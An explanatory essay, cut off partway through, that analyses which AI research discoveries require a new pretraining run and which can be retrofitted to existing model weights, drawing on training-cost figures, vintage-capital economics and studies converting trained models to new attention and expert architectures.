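# AI research discoveries that can only be used through a new pretraining run

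## How a large language model is made, and what a pretraining run costs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It computes its predictions using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. Suppose a laboratory finishes training such a model after three months on thousands of chips, and the next day one of its researchers finds a better optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into a small change in the weights. With the new optimizer, the laboratory could have trained an equally good model with half the computing. But the discovery doesn't improve the existing model, because the optimizer is used only during training and the finished weights contain no copy of it to replace.

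Much of what AI researchers discover resembles that optimizer. It is part of the recipe for training a model, so it helps only when someone trains a new one. Other discoveries can be applied to a model that already exists. The need for a new run is manageable for a laboratory that trains new models all the time. It is a bigger problem for someone who has the weights of a strong model, perhaps because its developer published them, but far too little computing power to train another. How much bigger depends on what happens at each stage of training and on what a new run costs.

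### The stages, and what each leaves in the weights

Developers first choose an architecture, which fixes how many weights the model has and how the program combines them with the incoming text. They also choose a data mixture, meaning how much of the training text will be web pages, code, scientific papers and so on. Then they pick the optimizer and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each change to the weights. The weights start as random numbers, so the model contains no knowledge before training.

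Pretraining sets the values of the model's weights. Software splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. The average error is called the loss. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compiles the amounts of text used to train two small open models. The developers of SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens (about 32 terabytes) in the main stage and another 3.2 trillion in later stages, which many developers call mid-training. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 5.93 trillion and 150 billion. A model acquires most of its knowledge of grammar, facts and programming languages during pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

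Continued pretraining is the same procedure, but it starts from existing weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a large example in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its team continued training Kimi K2.5, another company's model with 1.04 trillion weights, on data that was mostly code. The loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily during training. To check that a lower loss led to a better product, the team gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The loss before reinforcement learning predicted the reward after it. Continued pretraining can therefore add new knowledge to an existing model. Cursor kept the architecture that Kimi's developer had chosen, apart from some extra layers it added to make the model run faster.

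Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then, usually, apply reinforcement learning. In Cursor's version, the system draws a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts on qualities such as correctness and brevity, and changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how much ability reinforcement learning adds. Some argue that it mostly makes a model more reliably produce solutions it could already find. If so, the average attempt should improve but the best of several should not. Cursor's team saw both improve, which is evidence against that view, though only for coding and largely on the company's own tests.

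Last, people run the model. Running it reads the weights without changing them, though better prompts, tools and repeated attempts can still improve the output.

Pretraining usually takes most of the computing. Training *EngGPT2* (2026), an open model, took about 250,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour) and cost roughly €500,000. Pretraining took 235,000 of those hours, mid-training 12,000, training on long documents 2,000 and post-training 4,000. Post-training also uses little of the text, with 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for Olmo 3, under 1% of the tokens used in earlier stages. These are small projects, and post-training may take a larger share at the largest laboratories. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, predicted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI would return to using more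 training compute once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

### FLOP and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one a second, they would need about 400 million years.

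FLOP can also be used to measure how good a discovery is. Benchmark scores are poorly suited to this because each benchmark has its own scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a measure based on compute instead. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one with the improvement, and their performance is measured. C′ is the estimated compute the old method would need to match the improved model's score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match what the new one reaches with 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

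That paper devised the measure for improvements that developers make after training, but the measure also works for a change of architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model with a new architecture and otherwise nearly the same settings as Olmo 3 7B. The size of the gain depended on what was measured. The new model reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and FLOP, a gain of about 1.5. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer, a gain of nearly 2.

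The gain can also depend on the size of the run, in which case the improvement is scale-dependent. A newsletter post from Epoch AI cites small experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain does not show whether an improvement can be applied to an existing model, so an architecture and a prompting technique can both have a gain of 2.

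### The final run and the research behind it

The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million. It calculated similar costs from rental prices of around $2 an hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. But both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which relies on xAI's vague public statements about how far it had scaled up from Grok 3. Other laboratories publish even less, so the record may be missing larger runs.

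Good models can cost far less. *Olmo 3* (2025) quotes $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and the estimate for Grok 4 is almost ninety times as high. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. Cost has grown more slowly because a dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected runs above $1 billion by 2027.

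All of these figures cover the final run that produces the released model. Before that run, companies experiment at smaller scale, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who says companies do this work first because they want to know that their methods are right before committing to a long and expensive pretraining run.

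How much goes on each? Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, worked it out for three companies:

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

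MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spend on research compute. For OpenAI the authors relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the final runs they took the models that each Chinese company released in a window shifted by one quarter, since the spending comes before the release, and looked up or estimated the FLOP for each. They then converted FLOP into money:

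cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The estimate assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, with values drawn from those ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied.

MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the company's final-run total and whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the research spending on Hailuo stays in the total. The shares are of spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP. But "final run" here includes post-training,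 so pretraining alone accounts for less than the table suggests. Despite these uncertainties, developing a training recipe costs several times as much as using it once.

Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier could learn from others what works and spend a larger share of its money on the run itself. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu do not conclude much from three companies.

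The totals have grown since. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and about half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. The article does not give a separate figure for the final training runs. If they took about a tenth of that, as at OpenAI in 2024, they would have cost roughly $600 million in six months, but that is a guess.

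### How long a run takes

Pretraining Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days. *Olmo 3* reports 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 on 1,024, with the rest spent on mid-training and training on long documents. Frontier runs last longer, and their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's fit to 38 models.

The same analysis puts the longest sensible run at about nine months. A laboratory that starts a very long run commits to today's chips and recipe, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Working backwards from that date gives an estimate of about six months for a typical frontier run in mid-2026.

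A small cluster cannot practically make up for its size by running longer. If the 1,024 GPUs that trained Olmo 3 32B were as fast as H100s, they would need about 27 years to do the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In theory, those chips could do the same work in six days.

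### Who cannot run large pretraining

A reasonable threshold for a "large" pretraining run is 10²⁶ FLOP, about what recent frontier training takes. A run of that size costs about $100 million at Grok 4's ratio of dollars to FLOP, or about $225 million by Denain and Wu's formula, with chips running at a quarter of peak speed and costing $2 an hour. An actor is unable to run large pretraining if it cannot fund a run of this size. This includes both a university group with a small cluster and some companies that train their own models, so three example budgets help distinguish them.

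| Example budget | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Compared with Grok 4's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 50,000 | $100,000 | about 1/5,000 |
| Open-model developer | 1 million | $2 million | about 1/250 |
| Mid-sized AI company | 70 million a year | $140 million | a little over 1/4 |

The research-group budget matches that of *LinMix* (2026), a study of data mixtures that used about 51,000 GPU-hours from first trials to final results. The study trained about 7,000 tiny models of 30 to 100 million weights and a few dozen larger ones. The largest had 4 billion weights and took 1,700 GPU-hours each. A group of this size can do real research on training recipes but has no prospect of using them at scale.

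Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took roughly one million GPU-hours. EngGPT2 took well under that, and the gap in computation is even larger because its developers used the older and slower A100 chip.

The company budget is MiniMax's research compute for a year, $140 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that would buy one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the run would use 70% of the budget. None of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied used even a quarter of its research compute for final runs. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs for all the models it released in 2025.

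## Improvements held in weights and improvements held in recipes

Some discoveries about AI models, such as a better optimizer, help only through new training, while others, such as a better prompt, work with existing models. Economists draw a similar distinction between embodied progress, which affects production only through new equipment, and disembodied progress, which does not require new equipment. For example, an airline that owns only propeller planes gains nothing from a better jet engine until it buys jets, but it can use a better timetable with the planes it already has.

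The jet engine example comes from Solow (2001), *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”*, a talk in which Robert Solow looked back at two economic growth models he built in the 1950s.

### Embodied technical change

Solow's 1957 model has the form

y = z F(k, l)

where y is output, k is capital (machines and buildings), l is labor and z is the state of technology. When z rises, every machine produces more, however old it is. Solow found this unrealistic, and his next model, published in 1960, moved technology into the purchase of new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write it as

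y = F(k, l)

dk/dt = q i − δk

Here i is spending on new equipment, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, and q is the amount of quality-adjusted equipment that one unit of spending buys. If q doubles while i is zero, output doesn't change. Equipment that a firm bought ten years ago still counts at the q of ten years ago, so economists call this a vintage capital model. In AI, the training run corresponds to i and the recipe to q. A model trained in 2024 benefits from the 2024 recipe, and later improvements to the recipe don't change it.

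Economists estimate q from prices. If equipment of constant quality becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods, q has risen. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) used this method in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* and concluded that progress in equipment accounts for most postwar growth in the United States. Greenwood and Jovanovic used the same model structure, with both z and q, and put the growth of q at 4% a year and that of z at 0.38%. Equipment has a weight of 0.17 in their production function and labor 0.70, so better equipment adds 0.17 × 4 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.97 percentage points, to annual growth. Disembodied progress adds 0.38 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.54 points. They report the shares of growth as 63% and 35%.

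The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) also allowed for better buildings. It inferred their rate of improvement from the rents of 200 office buildings, which were about 1.5% lower for each year of a building's age. It attributed 37% of growth to equipment, 15% to buildings and the remaining 48% to disembodied progress. The embodied share is above half in both calculations, but both infer technology from prices using a model of how markets work. Solow was worried that measurement had become so tied to assumptions about pricing.

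Solow also recalled that for decades hardly anyone could find embodiment in the data, and he suggested reasons. If firms replace machines at a steady pace, the average age of equipment barely changes, and the data look the same with or without embodiment. Or firms may be able to retrofit new technology to old capital "at a small expense", in which case embodiment hardly matters. He had heard that engineers design much chemical technology with retrofitting in mind. An airline that could fit the new engine to its old planes for 1% of the price of a jet would not care much that the technology was embodied. The expense of retrofitting matters just as much for AI models.

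### Where the analogy with machines fails

Copying a jet costs about as much as building the first one off the production line, whereas copying a file of weights costs almost nothing. Greenwood and Jovanovic distinguish the cost of inventing a technology, which society pays once, from the cost of implementing it, which society pays again for each user. They cite an estimate that implementation costs in the United States exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. With AI models, the training run that puts a recipe to use also needs to happen only once, and after that any number of people can use copies of the result. The ratio of costs is reversed too. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the rest of research compute cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs. (The comparison is loose, because the economy-wide estimate includes the cost of teaching people to use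 new technology.)

Weights hold an improvement if a copy of them is enough to benefit from it, while a recipe holds an improvement if someone must first train a model by that recipe. The difference matters because weights are so easy to copy. If a laboratory discovers a better optimizer the day after a training run, only the recipe holds that improvement. Once the laboratory trains its next model with the optimizer, the new weights hold the improvement too, and anyone with a copy benefits, even if they have never heard of the optimizer. They can see the model's architecture, since running the model requires it, but the weights come with no description of the optimizer or the data mixture.

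The analogy also fails because weights don't wear out and their owner can train them further. In one of Greenwood and Jovanovic's economic models, the owner of a plant cannot add to its capital after building it. Further training of an AI model can use a better optimizer and better data, but these improvements don't make the earlier compute more effective.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, uses a toy model to illustrate how slowly better algorithms raise the total effective compute used to train an existing system. The model starts with an AI system that took 10²⁹ FLOP to train over 100 days. Half of the same computing power is then used to keep training the system, and the other half is used to search for better algorithms. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four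 of the original ones, but the total has risen only from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹, measured in original FLOP. Even a fourfold better method takes months to change the total much because so much compute has already been spent.

### Three classes of discovery

Whether someone who holds a model can use a discovery depends on how much training stands in between. There are three possibilities:

- Immediate discoveries work on an existing model at once, with no further training. Better prompts and better tools are examples.
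- Retrofittable discoveries work on an existing model after some further training, which costs much less than the original pretraining.
- Fresh-run discoveries pay off in full only if someone pretrains a new model, or trains the old one for so long that it costs about as much.

A single number can place a discovery among them. The retrofit cost r is the compute that it takes to apply the discovery to an existing model, divided by the compute of that model's original pretraining, C₀:

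r = (compute for the retrofit) ÷ C₀

An immediate discovery has a retrofit cost of zero or almost zero. At a retrofit cost of 1, retrofitting the model saves nothing over training a new one from random weights.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed tool use, prompting, programs that organize a model's work, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Adapting a model to use one of these techniques always cost less than 10% of what pretraining cost, and often less than 0.1%. For a model that cost as much as Grok 4, 10% is about $49 million and 0.1% is about $490,000. The survey included only techniques that people apply after training, so it doesn't measure what share of all discoveries would be this cheap to retrofit.

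Post-training as a whole gives another reference point. For EngGPT2, repeating all of it would have a retrofit cost of about 1.7%.

The optimizer needs more care, because its owner can switch to the new one and carry on training. Suppose its compute-equivalent gain is g, and suppose that continued training simply adds to the total, as in Forethought's model. If the developer had known of the optimizer in time, the original run would have been worth g × C₀ FLOP of the old method. The existing model is worth C₀. Making up the difference takes (g − 1) × C₀ FLOP of the old method, or that amount divided by g with the new optimizer, which gives

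r = (g − 1) ÷ g = 1 − 1/g

Retrofitting a model with an optimizer that has a gain of 2 takes half as much compute as the original run. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, itself a large pretraining run. A bigger gain makes the retrofit take more compute, because the old model is further behind what a fresh run would produce. So an optimizer belongs with the fresh-run discoveries, even though it can be used on old weights.

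Retrofit cost doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. In the survey, most techniques left that unchanged, but some raised it by a factor of up to about 100, for instance by generating many answers and keeping the best. Retrofit cost also doesn't show how much of the benefit survives the retrofit, so a low cost means little without a measurement of the result. It also depends on the methods known at the time. If someone finds a cheaper conversion, a discovery that used to need a fresh run becomes retrofittable.

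Whether an improvement has to wait for a new training run can make a large difference to forecasts. Forethought's note uses two versions of a toy model of a future in which AI systems do all AI research. One treats every discovery as immediately usable, which the note describes as appropriate for prompting, tool use, quantization and perhaps fine-tuning. The other makes improvements wait for training. Software efficiency becomes infinite after about 5 months in the first version and about 16 months in the second. No real system would reach infinite efficiency, and the version with training also has less compute left for research, so only the ratio between the two times, about 3, is of interest.

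### Hard cases

Some discoveries are difficult to place, usually because the name covers several different things.

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. If a new kernel computes the same numbers in less time, an existing model can use it immediately, and the next training run becomes cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post whose author claims no experience of training language models, says that the FlashAttention kernel apparently made some training setups three times as fast and sped up others by less. Kernels are often specific to one type of chip, so someone with different hardware may not benefit.

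A faster kernel raises utilization but doesn't change the number of FLOP that training takes. The blog post warns against counting this gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for each other, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Recording a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms on top of the extra chips would count the same gain twice. Utilization also can't exceed 100%, so a company at 25% can gain at most a factor of 4.

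Quantizing a model means storing its weights with fewer bits each, so that it needs less memory. The owner can convert existing weights directly, and Forethought's note lists quantization among the improvements that apply instantly. However, the lower precision can make a model worse, and the most aggressive schemes may need further training to recover the loss. Mild quantization is therefore immediate, while a scheme that needs such training is retrofittable. Quantization makes a model cheaper but usually slightly less accurate, so it is useful to the owner without making the model more capable.

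A new tokenizer can, in principle, be retrofitted to a trained model. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the model has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary changes, the model's owner has to replace those weights and then train the model until the remaining layers work with the new ones. The amount of training needed depends on how quickly the old layers adapt.

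A new tokenizer probably brings too little benefit to justify much expense. The blog post cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of five refinements to the transformer, including better tokenizers, which together gave a gain of less than 1.5. It also discusses a 68% loss of performance from inefficient tokenization, but the author thinks this much larger figure comes from building a tokenizer on English text alone and then using it on many languages. If so, a new tokenizer would matter mainly to people using a model in languages its developer neglected.

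Developers have used different methods to lengthen the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Whether they can retrofit a longer window to an existing model depends on the method. YaRN, a technique for models trained mostly on short texts, extrapolates the existing attention layers (the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another) to longer texts. This gives the model a good starting point, so it needs much less training than it otherwise would, and developers can retrofit it at low cost. Other methods replace the attention layers with a design that uses less memory, and the old weights may not fit the new layers.

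In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule that scores the model's attempts. Someone with a better rule can run reinforcement learning again on the existing weights, so the discovery is retrofittable. At EngGPT2's proportions, this would take at most 1.7% of the compute used for pretraining, but if a laboratory uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the retrofit would take about as much compute as pretraining did.

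Which weights the person holds also matters. A developer normally keeps the base model and can repeat post-training from there. Someone who has only the finished model starts with weights that the old reward function has already shaped, and has to undo any bad behavior it caused. Using the scoring rule also requires problems to score, and the tests and practice environments do not come with the weights.

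Suppose researchers discover that a tenth of the pretraining text made the model worse. The developer can easily leave that text out of the next run, but the existing model is harder to fix because its weights contain no separate part that came from the bad text. If the text taught something specific, such as a false claim or a faulty way of writing code, fine-tuning on corrected examples may be enough to retrofit the finding. If the text was merely useless, it wasted compute that can't be recovered. The developer can train the model for longer on better text, but the same calculation applies as for the optimizer.

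### When a fresh run beats the weights someone already has

Consider someone who holds a model that its developer trained with C₀ FLOP, and who can afford a new run of only c FLOP. New discoveries have improved the recipe since the held model was trained. Let g be their accumulated compute-equivalent gain. By the definition of that gain, the old recipe would need g × c FLOP to match the new run. The held model got C₀ FLOP of the old recipe. So the new model is better only if

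g × c > C₀, or equivalently g > C₀ ÷ c

A new pretraining run produces a better model than an existing one only if the recipe's efficiency has improved by more than the ratio of the old run's compute to the new run's. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4, used 50 times the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which would cost about $10 million to $23 million, a tenth of the price of a large run. For the smaller run to produce a better model, its recipe would have to be more than 50 times as efficient. The new architecture in Olmo Hybrid made training about 1.5 times as efficient, measured by loss, and it would take ten independent improvements of that size to reach 50.

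The same ratio, c ÷ C₀, is the highest retrofit cost the person can cover with a budget of c. The table applies both rules to a model of Grok 4's size, assuming that the whole budget goes to one project and that the chips are as good as xAI's.

| Budget | Highest affordable retrofit cost | Gain needed for a fresh run to win |
|---|---|---|
| Research group (50,000 GPU-hours) | 0.02% | about 5,000 |
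| Open-model developer (1 million GPU-hours) | 0.4% | about 250 |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 2% | 50 |
| Mid-sized AI company (70 million GPU-hours) | 28% | about 3.5 |

The open-model developer can afford many of the techniques in the 2023 survey but cannot realistically overtake the held model with a new run. The mid-sized company needs a gain of only 3.5.

These thresholds rest on several assumptions, most of which favor the new run. One is that the run succeeds the first time, with no compute used for experiments. If a quarter of a 10²⁵ FLOP budget went to the run itself, a larger share than at any of Denain and Wu's three companies, the threshold would rise from 50 to 200.

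The condition is also correct only if the holder starts from a recipe as good as the one behind the held model. A frontier developer's private methods or data may have made its recipe, say, twice as efficient as anything public. The held weights contain that advantage, but the holder's own run would lack it, so public methods would have to improve by a factor of 100.

Immediate discoveries don't give the fresh run an advantage either, because the holder can use the same prompts and tools with the old model. The gain g must therefore leave them out. Some improvements are worth more in larger runs, so g must be the gain at the size of run in question. If the improvements overlap, g is smaller than the product of their separate gains.

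The most important assumption is that the holder leaves the old weights alone. In practice the same c FLOP could go on continued pretraining. Split the accumulated gain into a part a, from discoveries that also work in continued pretraining, such as optimizers and better data, and a part b, from those that require starting again, so that g = a × b. If continued training adds to the total as before, the old model reaches C₀ + a × c, and the fresh run wins only if

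a × b × c > C₀ + a × c, or equivalently a × (b − 1) > C₀ ÷ c

Suppose a is 20 and b is 3. The total gain is 60, which passes the simple test of 50. But 20 × (3 − 1) is 40, which is below 50, so continuing to train the old model is the better use of the compute. If b is 1, meaning every discovery also works in continued pretraining, a fresh run never wins, however large the gain. In practice, continued pretraining may yield less than the simple sum, for example if the model loses old abilities as it trains on new text. That would favor the fresh run.

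There are two other reasons a fresh run below the threshold can be justified. The holder can use the old model to write training text for the new one, which makes the new run more effective for the same FLOP. The condition also compares only the models' capability and leaves out the cost of running them. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would usually be much smaller than one trained with 5 × 10²⁶, and so much cheaper to run. A company that answers millions of simple questions a day might prefer the smaller model.

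## New architectures: what can be added to a trained model

Whether to train an existing model further or start again depends on how many discoveries work only when training starts from random weights. Some new architectures can be added to a trained model, even though its weights were learned for a different design. Developers have done this several times, and the conversion that needed the least training used less than 1% as many tokens as the original pretraining.

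### Why weights fit only one architecture

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. In attention, the model multiplies its internal representation of each token (a long list of numbers) by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it uses. Models run many copies of this process in parallel, called heads.

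The number and size of the attention heads determine the shape of each matrix, so a matrix from one design may not fit into another. Even a matrix that fits can be useless, because training adjusts queries and keys together, and a key matrix paired with a query matrix it wasn't trained with produces meaningless matches.

The Korean company Upstage ran into these limits when it built a 250-billion-weight model partly from its previous 102-billion-weight model. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team could reuse the weights that represent the vocabulary because the new model kept the old tokenizer. In 36 of the 48 layers, the team replaced standard attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of storing every earlier token. The old query matrices fit these layers, but the key and value matrices did not, because the old model had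 8 key-value heads and the new layers have 64.

Both models are also mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs (the experts) side by side and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. The old model had 128 experts per layer and the new one has 320, with no natural way to match them up. Upstage transferred 5.69 billion weights, or 5.6% of the old model, set the new model's other 244 billion weights to random values, and trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. Almost all of the random weights belong to the experts, so the increase in experts limited the transfer more than the new attention did.

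Copying weights into a new model can also fail without anyone noticing. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes growing a 120-billion-weight model from an earlier one, warns about software that matches weights by name. If a matrix has a different name in the new program, a lenient loader skips it, leaves it filled with random numbers and reports success. The new model has the right size and trains normally, but part of it lacks what the old model learned. The remedy is to go through the new model's list of names and find a source for each.

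Filling an architecture with weights from models that don't match it, without any training, is still a research problem. In *Agora* (2026), participants must write a program that fills a model of about 120 million weights from 141 open models, none of which has the same dimensions as the target.

### Starting from the old model

Conversion is easiest when the new architecture contains the old one as a special case. The transformer in *Names Don't Matter* (2026) has extra attention components for handling symbols that were not in its training data. With those components switched off, it is an ordinary transformer, so an existing model's weights need almost no adjustment. After fine-tuning on logic problems, the converted models were about as accurate as one trained from scratch, and they did better on one test of unfamiliar problems after a single pass through the data. The result is small-scale,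 but the principle applies to large models too.

Other changes reduce parts of the model, such as the number of key-value heads. The converted model starts out worse than the original and needs further training to recover. The better the conversion preserves what the old weights computed, the less training the model needs.

How much of a new architecture's benefit a conversion can keep also depends on what the architecture is for. Some architectures make a model cheaper to run, and the owner gets that benefit as soon as the converted model works, though how much accuracy the model loses is an open question. Other architectures make training more efficient. Converting to one of these, like switching to a better optimizer, helps only later training.

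### Fewer keys and values

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. The chip has to load this cache from memory for every new token, which often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. In 2019, multi-query attention shrank the cache by having all heads share one set of keys and values. It was fast but less accurate. Later designs recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping the cache small, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

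Grouped-query attention (GQA), one of these later designs, divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key and one value. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted an existing model by averaging the key matrices within each group, and likewise the value matrices. They then continued pretraining on the original data for 5% of the original number of steps.

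They tested this on T5 XXL, a Google language model, using seven summarization, translation and question-answering tasks. The original model averaged 47.2 points and took 1.51 seconds per sample. The converted model, with eight groups, averaged 47.1 points and took 0.28 seconds, so it was over five times as fast. Multi-query attention was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but scored 46.6.

Averaging the old heads worked better than keeping only the first head, which worked better than starting the shared head from random numbers. The more of the old model a method preserved, the better it worked. The GQA model was already fairly good before any extra training, but the multi-query model needed it to be useful. Beyond 10% extra training, neither improved much.

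Ainslie and colleagues lacked the compute to train a version of T5 XXL with grouped-query attention (GQA) from scratch, so their results don't show whether a fresh run would have done better. They did train several smaller multi-query models from scratch, but the loss spiked during pretraining and the models diverged when fine-tuned on long inputs. Converted multi-query models were more stable, so starting from old weights can have advantages besides saving compute.

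DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) goes further by compressing each token's key and value into one short vector. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for converting existing models to MLA. The main obstacle is how most models record word order. They rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. MLA can rotate only a few of these pairs, because the rest have to go through the compression.

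The conversion therefore has three steps:

1. For each head, find the pairs of numbers that have the most influence on the attention scores. Keep the rotation on those and remove it from the others.
2. Put the matrices for the unrotated keys and the values side by side in one large matrix W, and approximate it by two smaller ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the closest such approximation, gives W ≈ (UΣ^½)(Σ^½Vᵀ). The first factor compresses a token's representation and the second recovers the keys and values.
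3. Train the converted model on a small amount of text.

Ji and colleagues compared each converted model with a version that kept its original attention, using the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Extra tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Points lost with cache 69% smaller | Points lost with cache 87.5% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 2.25 billion | 0.38% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
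| SmolLM 360M | 2.25 billion | 0.38% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 6 billion | 0.6% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 billion | 0.3% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

(The abstract gives the share as 3% to 6%, which is ten times too high.) The largest model lost the least, although four models from two families are too few to establish a trend. The Llama 2 result is the most relevant to someone who has another company's weights, because Meta never published the model's pretraining data. Ji and colleagues had to use other text, and the conversion still worked.

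### Measuring what a conversion loses

*Q-First* (2026) is one of the few conversion studies that also trains a model from scratch in the new design. The design makes each layer's query available earlier, which helps when separate machines share the work of generating text. Trained from scratch, a model with this change is as good as one without it, as far as the experiments can measure. Converting Qwen3-0.6B, an existing model with 0.6 billion weights, raised its prediction error by 0.0746 bits per byte of text. Fine-tuning the query matrices reduced that increase to 0.0142, and fine-tuning the output matrices as well reduced it to 0.0114. Fine-tuning therefore removed 81% to 85% of the increase, and a fresh run would have avoided the rest. A version with 4 billion weights ended up with a smaller increase, 0.0073.

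*Q-First* also shows why a converted model should be compared with an original that has had the same extra training. After fine-tuning, the converted model scored better than the untouched original because the fine-tuning had adapted it to the text used in the test. The gain from this adaptation was several times larger than the loss from the conversion.

An owner can also limit the damage by converting only part of a model. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) replaces some of the MLP matrices in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with Monarch matrices, then fine-tunes the model. A Monarch matrix represents a large weight matrix as a product of structured factors containing fewer numbers. Replacing two of the matrices in each MLP gave a lower loss than replacing all of them, even though both versions had about the same number of weights. The paper treats pretraining with Monarch matrices as a separate problem,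 because a model that has them from the start has no lost performance to recover.

### From one MLP to many experts

A mixture of experts is a more attractive addition because it can improve the model itself. It adds weights without adding much computation per token, since each token uses only a few experts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that it makes training about 2 times as efficient. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 times, with larger gains for larger runs.

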